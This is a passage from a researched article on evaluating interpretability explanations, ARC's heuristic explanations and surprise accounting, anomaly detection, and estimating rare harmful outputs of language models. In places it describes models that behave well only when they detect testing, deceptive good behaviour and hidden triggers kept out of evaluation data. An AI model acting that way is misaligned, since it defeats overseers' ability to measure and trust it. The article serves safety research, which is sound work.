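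The second case was induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B after the next A. A simple account of how a two-layer model does this recovered only 35% of the performance. This rose to 86% when the researchers allowed information to flow along more paths, for example by letting the model compare three consecutive tokens instead of one.

Scores of 72% or 86% are hard to interpret. Some months later, one of the researchers commented that they had been wrong to think they knew how. A score of 95% would have persuaded them that an explanation was basically correct, but lower scores could mean that it was mostly right or that it was too incomplete to be useful for safety. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that these results led the group to abandon interpretability research, and that he thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model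 that wasn't a toy.

### What a small average loss leaves open

A part can matter even if swapping it does almost no harm on average, and this can happen in several ways.

Errors on different inputs can cancel. If a swap turns 20 right answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into right ones, accuracy stays the same although 40 answers have changed. Li and Janson avoid this by comparing each output with the intact network's output. Causal scrubbing usually compares average losses, so errors can still cancel. Redwood Research describes a related problem with parts that suppress a rule of thumb where it would mislead the network. On inputs where the rule works, these parts only hurt performance, so an explanation that omits them gets too high a score. This can hide the fact that the explanation has also missed something useful.

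Swaps can also break correlations. The earlier network of 1,000 weak mechanisms fails when their sum exceeds 2, and on one input in a million all of them push up. If each mechanism's activity comes from a separate random input, the mechanisms become independent and the failure rate falls from one in a million to about one in 8 billion. If all the activity comes from the same other input, the rate stays at one in a million, but the failures move to different inputs. The average loss is tiny either way. Redwood Research points out that breaking up correlated interference can make an incomplete hypothesis look more accurate than it is.

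Ablation can also make unimportant parts look important. If one part adds +1 whenever another adds −1, and vice versa, the pair has no effect on the sum. Swapping only one of them creates an error of 2 half the time, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that both were important.

Finally, resampling can only use activity that occurs in the data. In the example with 1,000 inputs, a random sample of 100 would miss the input with activity −9 about 90% of the time. Resampling would then cause no errors. Even pessimal ablation would cause none if the researcher took $R$ from the sample, because the observed range would be 3 to 5. A proof therefore has to derive its limits from the weights.

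The shortage of data is worse for detailed hypotheses. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with one particular first name at three exact positions and a last name after each. Probably only one such text exists on the web, so there is no other text to swap it with. Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset.

An explanation can still lead to predictions about inputs outside the test data. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code with most weights fixed at zero, then found circuits by freezing everything else at its average. One circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checking whether the result is high enough. The researchers inferred from this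 mechanism that a longer list would dilute the average, and the intact model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This failure could not have been predicted from the circuit's ablation score alone.

A small average loss only weakly limits how often dangerous changes in the output can occur. If the true average is 0.01 and every dangerous change has a loss of at least 5, at most 0.2% of swaps can cause one. To lower that limit to one in a million, the average would have to be at most 0.000005. The researcher would also have to be sure the sample had not missed the rare inputs that contribute most to the average.

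### Two checks on the max-of-4 networks

Gross and colleagues used average-case tests alongside their proofs. In one test, they used zero ablation to remove the influence of position on attention, and average accuracy moved from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The networks differed from each other by much more than that (the standard deviation was 0.0015 before and 0.0011 after), which is good evidence that this influence has practically no effect on overall accuracy. But 0.0001 of 16.8 million sequences is still about 1,700, and since that is the net change, the answer could have changed on more sequences than that. The proofs could not simply ignore the influence of position, so they allowed for the worst effect it could have.

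The other check compared the leftover attention weights with random ones. In an online discussion, the researchers described the result as a noise bound about four standard deviations worse than random. That figure refers only to the largest difference within a row of the leftover product, not to provable accuracy. In one network the largest difference was 1.85, against an average of 1.31 for random weights. Random weights made by shuffling the real entries gave almost the same result as weights drawn from a normal distribution.

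Four standard deviations measures how confidently one can reject randomness, not how large the error is. Across all 151 networks, the real value averaged 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The comparison also differs from resampling ablation, which leaves the weights unchanged and swaps activations between inputs.

### What each result supports

| Ablation | What a low average loss supports | What else could explain a high one |
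|---|---|---|
| Zero | The network can do without the part on the tested distribution | Later layers relied on a constant offset |
| Mean | Variation in the part's activity adds little on average | The average is a value that the part never takes |
| Resampling | A typical value does nearly as well as the actual one on average | The new value contradicts the rest of the input |
| Optimal | Some constant can stand in for the part on the tested distribution | Every constant misleads later layers to some extent |
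| Pessimal | The output stays close whatever the part does within $R$, except perhaps on a few inputs | The worst combinations never occur |

The last row is also the best argument for resampling. In the example, the network is right on all 1,000 inputs, but on only 0.1% of them under pessimal ablation. Pessimal ablation pairs an activity of −9 with ordinary inputs, but in the real network −9 occurs only when everything else contributes 12. A proof could use that fact if someone found and proved it. Otherwise, the proof has to count hundreds of failures that cannot happen.

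Redwood Research also argues that resampling fits the question researchers usually ask. When they call a part unimportant, they mean that the network's behaviour doesn't depend on how the part's activity varies between inputs. They rarely mean that the network would work with any value there, since extremely large values would disrupt almost any network, even if the part carried no relevant information. Resampling tests this dependence directly, because it keeps the part's usual range of values and breaks only their link to the current input. It just requires running the network, so it works on models far too large for any existing proof.

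## Heuristic explanations and surprise accounting

A proof has to allow for every way the unexplained parts of a network could combine, and an ablation test shows only how they combine on sampled inputs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for a third option, the heuristic explanation. Like a proof, it starts from the exact definition of the network, but it assumes that the network's parts are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. This gives a best estimate instead of a bound, and the estimate changes as people point out more relations. Mathematicians have long reasoned about prime numbers in this way.

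### The presumption of independence

Twin primes are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. To estimate how many pairs there are up to a large number $N$, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from the fact that a random whole number up to $N$ is prime with probability of about $1/\ln N$. The probability that $x$ and $x+2$ are both prime is extremely hard to calculate. Knowing nothing about how the two events are related, they presume independence and multiply:

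$$\Pr(A \text{ and } B) \approx \Pr(A)\,\Pr(B)$$

This gives about $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs. The number grows without limit as $N$ grows, so there should be infinitely many twin primes.

Anyone can then improve the estimate by pointing out a relation between $x$ and $x+2$. If $x$ is an odd prime, $x+2$ is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections partly offset this one, leaving a net increase of about 32%. Adding up the corrected probability for every number up to 100 million gives about 440,400 twin prime pairs, and the true count is 440,312.

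The same method fails for primes that differ by 1. If we overlook that one of any two consecutive numbers is even, it again predicts infinitely many pairs with probability 1, but the only pair is 2 and 3. So even an estimated probability of 100% accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from chance, and not for the possibility that someone has overlooked a relation.

Some relations are much harder to notice. For $a^3 + b^3 = c^3$, the method predicts infinitely many solutions, with about three among values of $a$ and $b$ up to a million. A search of that range finds none, which would happen by luck about 5% of the time. The real reason is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. Analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, and since there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This lowers the estimated probability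 that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

Christiano and colleagues consider such a dramatic reversal unusual. Euler conjectured that $a^4 + b^4 + c^4 = d^4$ has no solutions in positive integers, whereas the presumption of independence predicts infinitely many rare ones. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. The smallest solution has $d = 422{,}481$.

### Why a lack of structure is hard to prove

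Suppose a function $f$ gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no discernible pattern. Consider the claim that, for every $N$ above 100, more than 1% of the first $N$ values are 1. If the values behave like coin flips, the chance that the claim is false is less than 1 in $10^{27}$. But a proof would have to use some structure in $f$ that guarantees enough ones, and a patternless function has none. Christiano and colleagues suspect that many such claims are true but unprovable. They think mathematicians can prove as much as they do partly because they study subjects with a lot of structure.

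ARC gives the digits of π as an example. Treating them as random suggests that a tenth are zeros, which mathematicians believe but had not proved when ARC wrote. Similarly, treating gas molecules as unrelated gives a good estimate of how a gas spreads through a room, but a proof would have to exclude every organized pattern that could arise. Christiano and colleagues observe that for some physical systems this would mean proving that life is unlikely to evolve there.

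The leftover matrices in the max-of-4 networks presented the same problem on a small scale. A heuristic explanation of those networks would start from the assumption that the leftover errors don't line up. Interpretability researchers already reason like this informally. When strong weights connect a curve-detecting neuron to a similar neuron in a later layer, they conclude that the first activates the second. A proof would have to rule out a third neuron that cancels the effect, but they assume there isn't one until somebody finds one.

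### Counting surprise in bits

An estimate that anyone can revise needs some measure of quality, or else people could simply keep adding assumptions until it came out right. ARC proposes surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the things in the explanation that happened to work out for no stated reason. Each such yes-or-no choice adds one bit. The second term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. If the explanation gives an event probability $p$, the event has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. The first term corresponds to a proof's length and the second to its tightness, but here both are measured in bits, so they can be added.

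ARC's example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. They feed into two halves, each made of seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines the halves. Some of the wires have NOT gates, which flip the value. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all $2^8 = 256$ input combinations.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Estimated chance of TRUE | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
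|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 256 × 1 = 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 0.75 | 256 × 0.4150 = 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 1 + 15 = 16 | 0.78125 | 256 × 0.3561 = 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 16 + 7 = 23 | 1 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is treated as a coin flip, so 256 TRUEs in a row amount to 256 bits of surprise. Checking every input by brute force doesn't reduce this total, because each of the 256 checks then succeeds for no stated reason. Christiano and colleagues count such a proof as a valid but very bad explanation.

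The final OR gate outputs FALSE only if both halves do, which happens a quarter of the time if the halves are independent. Specifying that the gate is an OR and not an AND adds one bit to the explanation, and the surprise of each TRUE falls to $\log_2(1/0.75) = 0.415$ bits.

Next, the explainer compares the 15 matching pairs of wires in the two halves. In the eight pairs that carry the inputs, exactly one wire in each has a NOT gate, so the two values are always opposite. In the other seven pairs, either both wires have a NOT gate or neither does. Specifying this takes 15 bits. The correlation is −1 at the inputs and halves at each layer of gates, because two matching gates are equally likely to be of different types or the same type, given no information about the types. If the types differ, the outputs remain exact opposites, and if they are the same, the outputs are uncorrelated on average.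 After three layers the correlation is −0.125, which lowers the chance that both halves are FALSE from 0.25 to 0.21875. The extra 15 bits of explanation reduce the surprise by just over 15 bits.

The last step is to notice that every AND gate in one half matches an OR gate in the other. Stating this takes seven bits and tells us that the halves always have opposite values. One of them must therefore be TRUE, so there is no surprise left to explain.

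ARC knows from how it made the circuit that the total can't go much below 23 bits. It chose one half at random, then copied and negated it to make the other half. To get the same result by luck, 23 binary choices would have had to come out right, a chance of about 1 in 8 million. For other systems, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

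This standard would suit the long tail of weak mechanisms. The explanation doesn't have to be readable by people, so it can include thousands of these mechanisms as long as each saves more bits than it takes to describe. Even a lookup table is good enough for facts that a network has memorized, if nothing shorter accounts for them.

### An estimate for a small transformer

ARC has also published a draft estimate for a network that finds the largest of several numbers. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) uses a one-layer transformer like those of Gross and colleagues, with ten different numbers in each input. Wu wanted to estimate the network's soft accuracy, the average probability it assigns to the right answer.

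For each possible largest number from 1 to 64, he estimated in turn the attention scores, attention weights, output scores and probability of the right answer. He summarized each distribution by ten values, the average of each tenth from lowest to highest. When he combined quantities without knowing how they were related, such as the attention scores of the nine smaller numbers, he treated them as independent.

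The calculation took about three seconds and gave 0.99992, compared with a measured value of 0.99990. For ten numbers, the cubic proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 91.4%, although that figure is for other networks and is a share of right answers rather than an average probability.

Gabriel Wu also made 100 damaged copies of the network by adding random noise to every weight. The estimate was about 2.5 percentage points too high on average for these copies, whereas a proved lower bound can never be too high. Using more than ten values per distribution always lowered the estimate, so part of the error probably comes from the coarse summaries rather than the independence assumptions.

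He did not work out the total surprise. He thought the budget should be roughly the number of weights in the network, and strongly suspected that his explanation would exceed it. So although the estimate for the trained network is accurate, only the circuit example has a complete score, and it is not a trained network. Random sampling could also have measured this soft accuracy, as it did for the comparison. Estimates of this kind would be most valuable for probabilities too small to measure by sampling.

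### The no-coincidence principle

ARC assumes that a surprising behaviour has an explanation. This idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect somebody to find out why.

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, in which no two inputs give the same output. The circuits have $3n$ input bits and $3n$ output bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. For $n = 10$, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled them at random, each output would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of also ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 outputs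 would be expected to do so. The chance that none do is about $e^{-1024}$, or 1 in $10^{445}$.

Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has it for a reason that can be written down briefly. More precisely, it is that there is an efficient program that takes a circuit and a short hint, and that accepts every circuit with the property when given the right hint but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the hint.

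If the 99% were 100%, the program would be a perfect proof checker for the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The 99% version lets the program accept a few circuits that only look as though they should have the property. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

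In reply to the worry that some coincidences are just luck, Jacob Hilton of ARC said that a coincidence needs an explanation only if it is unlikely relative to the length of its description. For example, ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and these need no explanation.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, finds the principle dubious even in mathematics. He cites the Hadamard conjecture, which says that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it.

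After three months at ARC, Dmitry Vaintrob thought it was a mistake to look for one theory that covered both logical proof and statistical guesswork, and that the twin prime example did not support the idea. He later changed his mind because of the no-coincidence principle. If a circuit always outputs 0, the reason might be a theorem that the circuit checks or a statistical bias in its gates, so a complete list of reasons would have to include both kinds. He still expects any fully general version to fail, because cryptography can hide the reason for a behaviour and some true statements have no proof.

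### Rules for an estimator

Heuristic explanations lack the formal language and checking programs that proofs have. Christiano and colleagues looked for an estimator that could serve as the checker, taking a quantity and a set of arguments and returning a best guess. They wanted its estimates to obey some basic rules. For example, the estimate for a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and if somebody proves that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate should not be negative. Repeating an argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator that satisfied all their rules.

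The rule about proofs is surprisingly hard to combine with the presumption of independence. Suppose $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is 0.9, and so is the correlation between $Y$ and $Z$, but nobody has calculated the one between $X$ and $Z$. If the estimator assumes that it is 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(X - 2Y + Z)^2] = 6 - 3.6 - 3.6 + 0 = -1.2$$

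which is impossible, since a square is never negative. A better guess for the missing correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an average of 0.42. Christiano and colleagues knew how to make this repair for pairs of variables, but not efficiently for larger groups. Their own best candidate for an estimator, cumulant propagation, fails in this way.

True arguments can also mislead. In the network of 1,000 weak mechanisms, suppose that on one input exactly 500 push up and 500 push down, so the sum is 0. Somebody who computes and presents only the 500 that push up moves the estimate to 5, even though every argument is correct. Letting an opponent respond doesn't always solve the problem, since one side may have more effective arguments available. Unlike a proof, a heuristic estimate therefore deserves trust only if whoever chose the arguments was not trying to push it in a particular direction.

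*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the rule that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. For example, with no calculation, the best guess for the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120 is 20 × 4.5 = 90. The sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5, so calculating it raises the guess to 90.5. If the estimator had already expected its guess to end up at 90.5, its first guess should have been 90.5.

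The rule is intuitive but hard to state precisely. One version requires the estimator to estimate its own future output, but an estimator could satisfy it by treating such questions as a special case. Another requires the estimator's errors to average to zero over a set of problems. The paper tests this version on two kinds of problem, runs into obstacles with both and rejects it, leaving the right formulation open.

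### Objections to the scoring

The bit counts in the circuit example depend on an arbitrary choice. Specifying the final OR gate takes one bit only because the explainer assumed that it had to be either an AND or an OR. There are 16 possible gates with two inputs, and choosing one of them takes four bits. If the seven matching pairs of gates also take four bits each, the total rises from 23 to 47. The full explanation is still far better than the others, but the 0.08-bit advantage of the pattern of NOT gates over the single OR gate means very little. ARC accepted this objection in an online discussion, saying that the arbitrary reference class was one obstacle to a formal theory and that the core of the problem was unresolved.

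Readers also asked how surprise accounting differs from minimum description length, an established method that chooses the model giving the shortest combined description of the model and the data. ARC replied that the two share a basic idea but have different purposes. Given 256 inputs that all lead to TRUE, minimum description length would choose a trivial circuit that ignores its inputs, whereas surprise accounting has to explain the circuit that actually exists. The difference is real, but a description length also depends on the choice of language, so the similarity doesn't make the number of bits assigned to each part of an explanation any less arbitrary.

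Finding the explanation may be harder than scoring it. ARC hopes to start with a general explanation that has adjustable parameters and tune them by gradient descent while the network trains. The circuit shows one way this could go wrong. Suppose a search starts from the final OR gate and adds the matching pairs of NOT wires one at a time, at one bit each. By my accounting, matching a pair at the inputs doesn't lower the total until the three pairs between it and the final gate are also matched, so the total first climbs to about 110. It stays above its starting value of 107.25 until the fifteenth pair is matched, then drops to 107.17. A search that accepted only improvements would stop at the OR gate and never reach 23.

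Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, is more worried about what the search would spend its effort on. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* gives the example of GPT-2 completing "Barack" with "Obama", a brute fact that the network learned from its training text, with no deeper reason to find. But we can't treat "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, because the good behavior could be deceptive.

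Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not the theory of gravity that connects them. An explainer rewarded for short explanations might use up its budget working out that theory before it reached anything relevant to safety.

One reply was that training already solves a similar problem. It leads a network to memorize Obama's name but to find a general pattern in falling objects, without anyone telling it which to do. A score that mirrored training closely enough might give the same results. Matolcsi answered that training spends capacity on whatever improves performance, whereas the explainer would have to explain scheming even if scheming had no effect on performance, while ignoring everything else that had no effect. An ARC researcher later agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem of brute facts and thought the problem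 worth tackling in parallel with the mathematics. Matolcsi put the chance that the full plan would work at close to zero, and said that his former colleagues usually put it at 10% to 20%.

### Why a good score can miss a rare mechanism

The earlier network of 1,000 weak mechanisms fails mainly because all of them push up together on one input in a million. An explainer who doesn't know this and assumes the mechanisms are independent will estimate the error rate at about 1 in 8 billion.

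If the score uses the network's behaviour on 10,000 random inputs, those inputs will almost certainly include no errors, and the independence assumption then leaves almost no surprise. Describing the rare coincidence would add bits to the explanation and remove almost none from the surprise, so the best-scoring explanation omits it.

With 10 million inputs, the explainer should expect about ten errors. Each has a surprise of $\log_2(8 \text{ billion})$, or about 33 bits, under the independence assumption. Identifying exactly which inputs cause errors would therefore save about 330 bits. In general, if the true error rate is $p$, the estimated rate is $q$ and the score covers $n$ inputs, describing the mechanism is worthwhile only if it costs less than about

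$$n\,p\,\log_2(1/q)$$

bits. For a trigger that an attacker has kept out of all the scored inputs, this is zero.

An estimate can be accurate for typical cases and badly wrong about the tail, as an example from Christiano and colleagues shows. Fifteen frictionless balls start on the left half of a pool table, moving in random directions. If we treat their positions and velocities as independent, we predict that the balls spread out quickly and that the imbalance towards the left shrinks exponentially with time. But there is a small chance that all 15 are moving almost exactly parallel to the dividing line and so stay on the left. This chance shrinks only as $1/t^{15}$, where $t$ is the elapsed time. After long enough, this rare pattern accounts for most of the real imbalance, though the independence assumption still predicts very well where the balls usually are.

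One response is to explain how often a separate detector flags the network's output as catastrophic, rather than the network's average performance. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. Explaining catastrophes directs effort to the behaviour that matters. But as long as the detector has never fired on the scored inputs, an explanation that misses the dangerous mechanism can score as well as one that includes it. The explainer would have to find the mechanism in the weights without any improvement in score for doing so.

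Mechanistic anomaly detection is another response, and it doesn't require finding the mechanism in advance. The explainer first accounts for the network's good behaviour on ordinary inputs, then checks whether the same explanation covers each new input. On the one-in-a-million input, the explanation predicts a sum near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.32, but the actual sum is 10, more than 30 standard deviations away. The operator can stop that output without knowing why the mechanisms lined up.

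In a large model, though, many harmless but unusual inputs would also use mechanisms that the explanation omits. An ARC researcher listed such false alarms among the objections that worried them most. The check also works on one input at a time, so even with a perfect detector, the operator would not know beforehand how often to expect trouble.

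## Measuring the probability of rare outputs in language models

Low probability estimation is the task of finding out, before a model's deployment, how often it will produce a particular kind of rare output. Given a model $M$, an input distribution $D$ and a yes-or-no test $C$ of the output, the goal is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1]$$

when the probability is too small to show up in a random test.

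ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives several reasons to estimate the probability of rare outputs. The hardest case is a model that looks for signs that it is being tested and behaves well only then. ARC suggests choosing a distribution broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to every input the model could receive after deployment, then estimating how often the model would cause a catastrophe on that distribution.

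### A task with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a version of the task in which they could check the estimates. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, that always output the token with the highest score. The rare event is that the model outputs one particular token $t$.

The eight input distributions are exact rules for generating random text, such as hexadecimal characters, English words, or capital letters after "He screamed:". Each distribution samples its tokens independently, so the probability of any input is easy to calculate.

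To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They chose as many as 256 target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. The estimation methods were limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs. In that many random runs, a token with a probability of 1 in 10 million has a 0.7% chance of appearing even once. The measured probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens, since a token with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

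### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which the event is more common, and corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. An input that is 1,000 times more likely under $q$ than under $p$ counts for only a thousandth.

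Suppose a network receives three words, each drawn uniformly from a list of 100, and fails only on "blue blue blue". The failure probability is 1 in a million. If we instead sample from a distribution $q$ that gives "blue" half the time at each position, the network fails on one input in eight, and each failure has a weight of $10^{-6} \div 1/8 = 8 \times 10^{-6}$. About 10 of 80 samples will be failures, which gives an estimate of $10 \times 8 \times 10^{-6} / 80 = 10^{-6}$. Sampling uniformly would take about 11 million inputs to reach the same precision.

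But suppose the network also fails on "green green green", so the true probability is 2 in a million. That input is even rarer under $q$ than under the original distribution. Almost every set of 80 samples misses it and gives an estimate of about 1 in a million. About one set in 100,000 includes it, and its weight is so large that the estimate jumps to nearly 10%. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible sets is exactly right, but nearly every individual estimate is too low. The accuracy of importance sampling therefore depends on how well the search finds inputs that cause the event.

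Wu and Hilton tried two searches. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses gradients to estimate how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score, makes the helpful tokens more likely, draws new inputs and repeats. It adjusts each position separately, so it can miss cases where the target scores highest only if, say, the last two tokens match.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations because it walks randomly through whole inputs. Each step proposes a replacement for one token and accepts or rejects it at random. In the long run, the walk visits each input with a frequency proportional to $p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's score and $T$ sets how strongly the walk favours high scores. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposal step from an algorithm that searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model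 past its safety training).

### Activation extrapolation

Both searches fail if they never find an input that produces the target. Activation extrapolation doesn't need such an input. It runs the model on ordinary random inputs, fits a probability distribution to the activations or output scores, and calculates the probability under that distribution that the target has the highest score.

The simplest version, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), uses a bell curve to model the gap between the target's logit (its output score) and the highest logit. If the gap averages −12 with a standard deviation of 2, the target is the top output only when the gap reaches 0. That is six standard deviations above average, which has a probability of about 1 in a billion under the bell curve. Wu and Hilton used a slightly modified formula with fitted constants.

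Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) applies ARC's presumption of independence to the activations just before the output scores. It splits each activation vector into a part $a$ along one chosen direction and a remainder $b$, so that $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated. It then treats them as independent and combines the $a$ from one input with the $b$ from another. The estimate is the share of combinations for which the model would output the target.

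Suppose the model outputs the target only when $a$ and $b$ are both unusual in a particular way, and each is unusual on one input in 10,000. If they are independent, the model outputs the target on one input in 100 million. A sample of 65,536 inputs would almost certainly not include such an input, but it would include about 6.6 unusual values of $a$ and 6.6 of $b$. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 would produce the target, so the estimate is correct at about one in 100 million. Sorting the values of $a$ lets the method count these combinations without checking every one.

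### Which method won

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by the Itakura–Saito loss, $p/q - \ln(p/q) - 1$, which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table below shows averages over the eight distributions. The last column shows a typical error factor instead, which I calculated from the squared error of the logarithm. "Best constant" gives every token the same estimate and stands in for plain random sampling.

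| Method | Loss, 1 layer | Loss, 2 layers | Loss, 4 layers | Typical error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14-fold |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12-fold |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9-fold |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7-fold |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5-fold |

Importance sampling performed best overall, and every method beat plain sampling, though GLD only barely. MHIS did best on the largest model, probably because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. The results varied a lot between distributions. For the four-layer model on random Spanish text, QLD (1.77) did better than MHIS (2.19) but slightly worse than ITGIS (1.66).

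The comparison favoured importance sampling in one respect, because ITGIS and MHIS needed a new set of runs for every target token, while QLD reused one set for all of them. However, ARC says more advanced sampling methods might have done even better, but its researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in extrapolation.

Even a 5-fold error depends on adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Wu and Hilton made this adjustment because many estimates were exactly 0, which gives an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that someone auditing a real model wouldn't know any of those true probabilities. They propose a loss that stays finite at 0 and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

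They also tested a new extrapolation method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, it can estimate a probability of 1 in a million as the product of six successive steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. It beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models when underestimates and overestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough might well prefer that bias.

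### Why fitted tails go wrong

QLD relies on the assumption that uncorrelated parts of an activation are independent, which is false for real activations. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples than its usual budget, it improved but then levelled off at a worse score than the importance sampling methods, so the independence assumption was the limit. Parulekar and Liu note that a few activations in language models take extreme values, and that these outliers can survive the step that removes correlations. Combining an outlier from one input with the rest of another input's activation can produce activations that no real input would cause. In their experiments, this mainly led to overestimates.

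The choice of direction also affects how many samples QLD needs. In a simplified case with two Gaussian variables, it needs about $p^{-1/2}$ samples if both parts matter equally to the target, $p^{-5/9}$ if one matters twice as much as the other, and $p^{-1}$ if only one matters. For a probability $p$ of 1 in a billion, that is about 32,000, 100,000 and 1 billion samples.

A sample of ordinary inputs may also reveal nothing about the mechanism that causes a failure, as with the one-in-a-million coincidence in the earlier network of 1,000 weak mechanisms. In that case, fitting the sample better wouldn't help, and the information would have to come from the weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) takes this approach for networks with random weights.

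### Training a model to lower the estimate

If an estimate of the probability of bad behaviour is a smooth function of the weights, a developer can train the model to lower it. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, the standard method of searching for inputs that cause bad behaviour and training on them. The estimate is a weighted sum over the bad inputs that the search found, so training can lower it only by changing the model's behaviour on those inputs. If the search found none, the estimate is 0 and there is nothing to train on.

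Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate even when no bad input has been found, so minimizing that estimate could reduce undiscovered failures. In this sense, minimizing a probability estimate generalizes adversarial training. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Finding an input that produces a particular code is computationally infeasible, but treating the code as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$.

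This is a good argument for wanting such methods, but existing ones are far from supporting it. Training would exploit any error in the estimator's assumptions. For example, it could lower QLD's estimate by changing the activations on ordinary inputs, without changing the model's behavior on the rare inputs that matter.

Wu and Hilton also studied only single tokens, which a developer could block. The failures that matter in practice usually involve long answers or sequences of actions. These failures can be defined by another model's output, such as whether GPT-4 classifies a piece of code as containing a bug.

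### Random queries and random answers

Deployed language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same query can get a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the answer to query $x$ is harmful. The overall failure probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[r(x)]$$

Wu and Hilton's models are deterministic, so $r(x)$ is always 0 or 1 and all the randomness comes from the inputs. Most newer work fixes a query and estimates $r(x)$.

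Two models with the same average failure rate can pose very different risks. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful answer to any query, while another always gives a harmful answer to one query in 10,000 and never to the rest. Both fail on 1 in 10,000 random queries on average. But someone who picks a random query and repeats it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer from the first model, and only a 1 in 10,000 chance from the second.

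Angell and colleagues found that models often have a small but non-zero risk of giving harmful answers. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

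### Sampling from an unsafe copy

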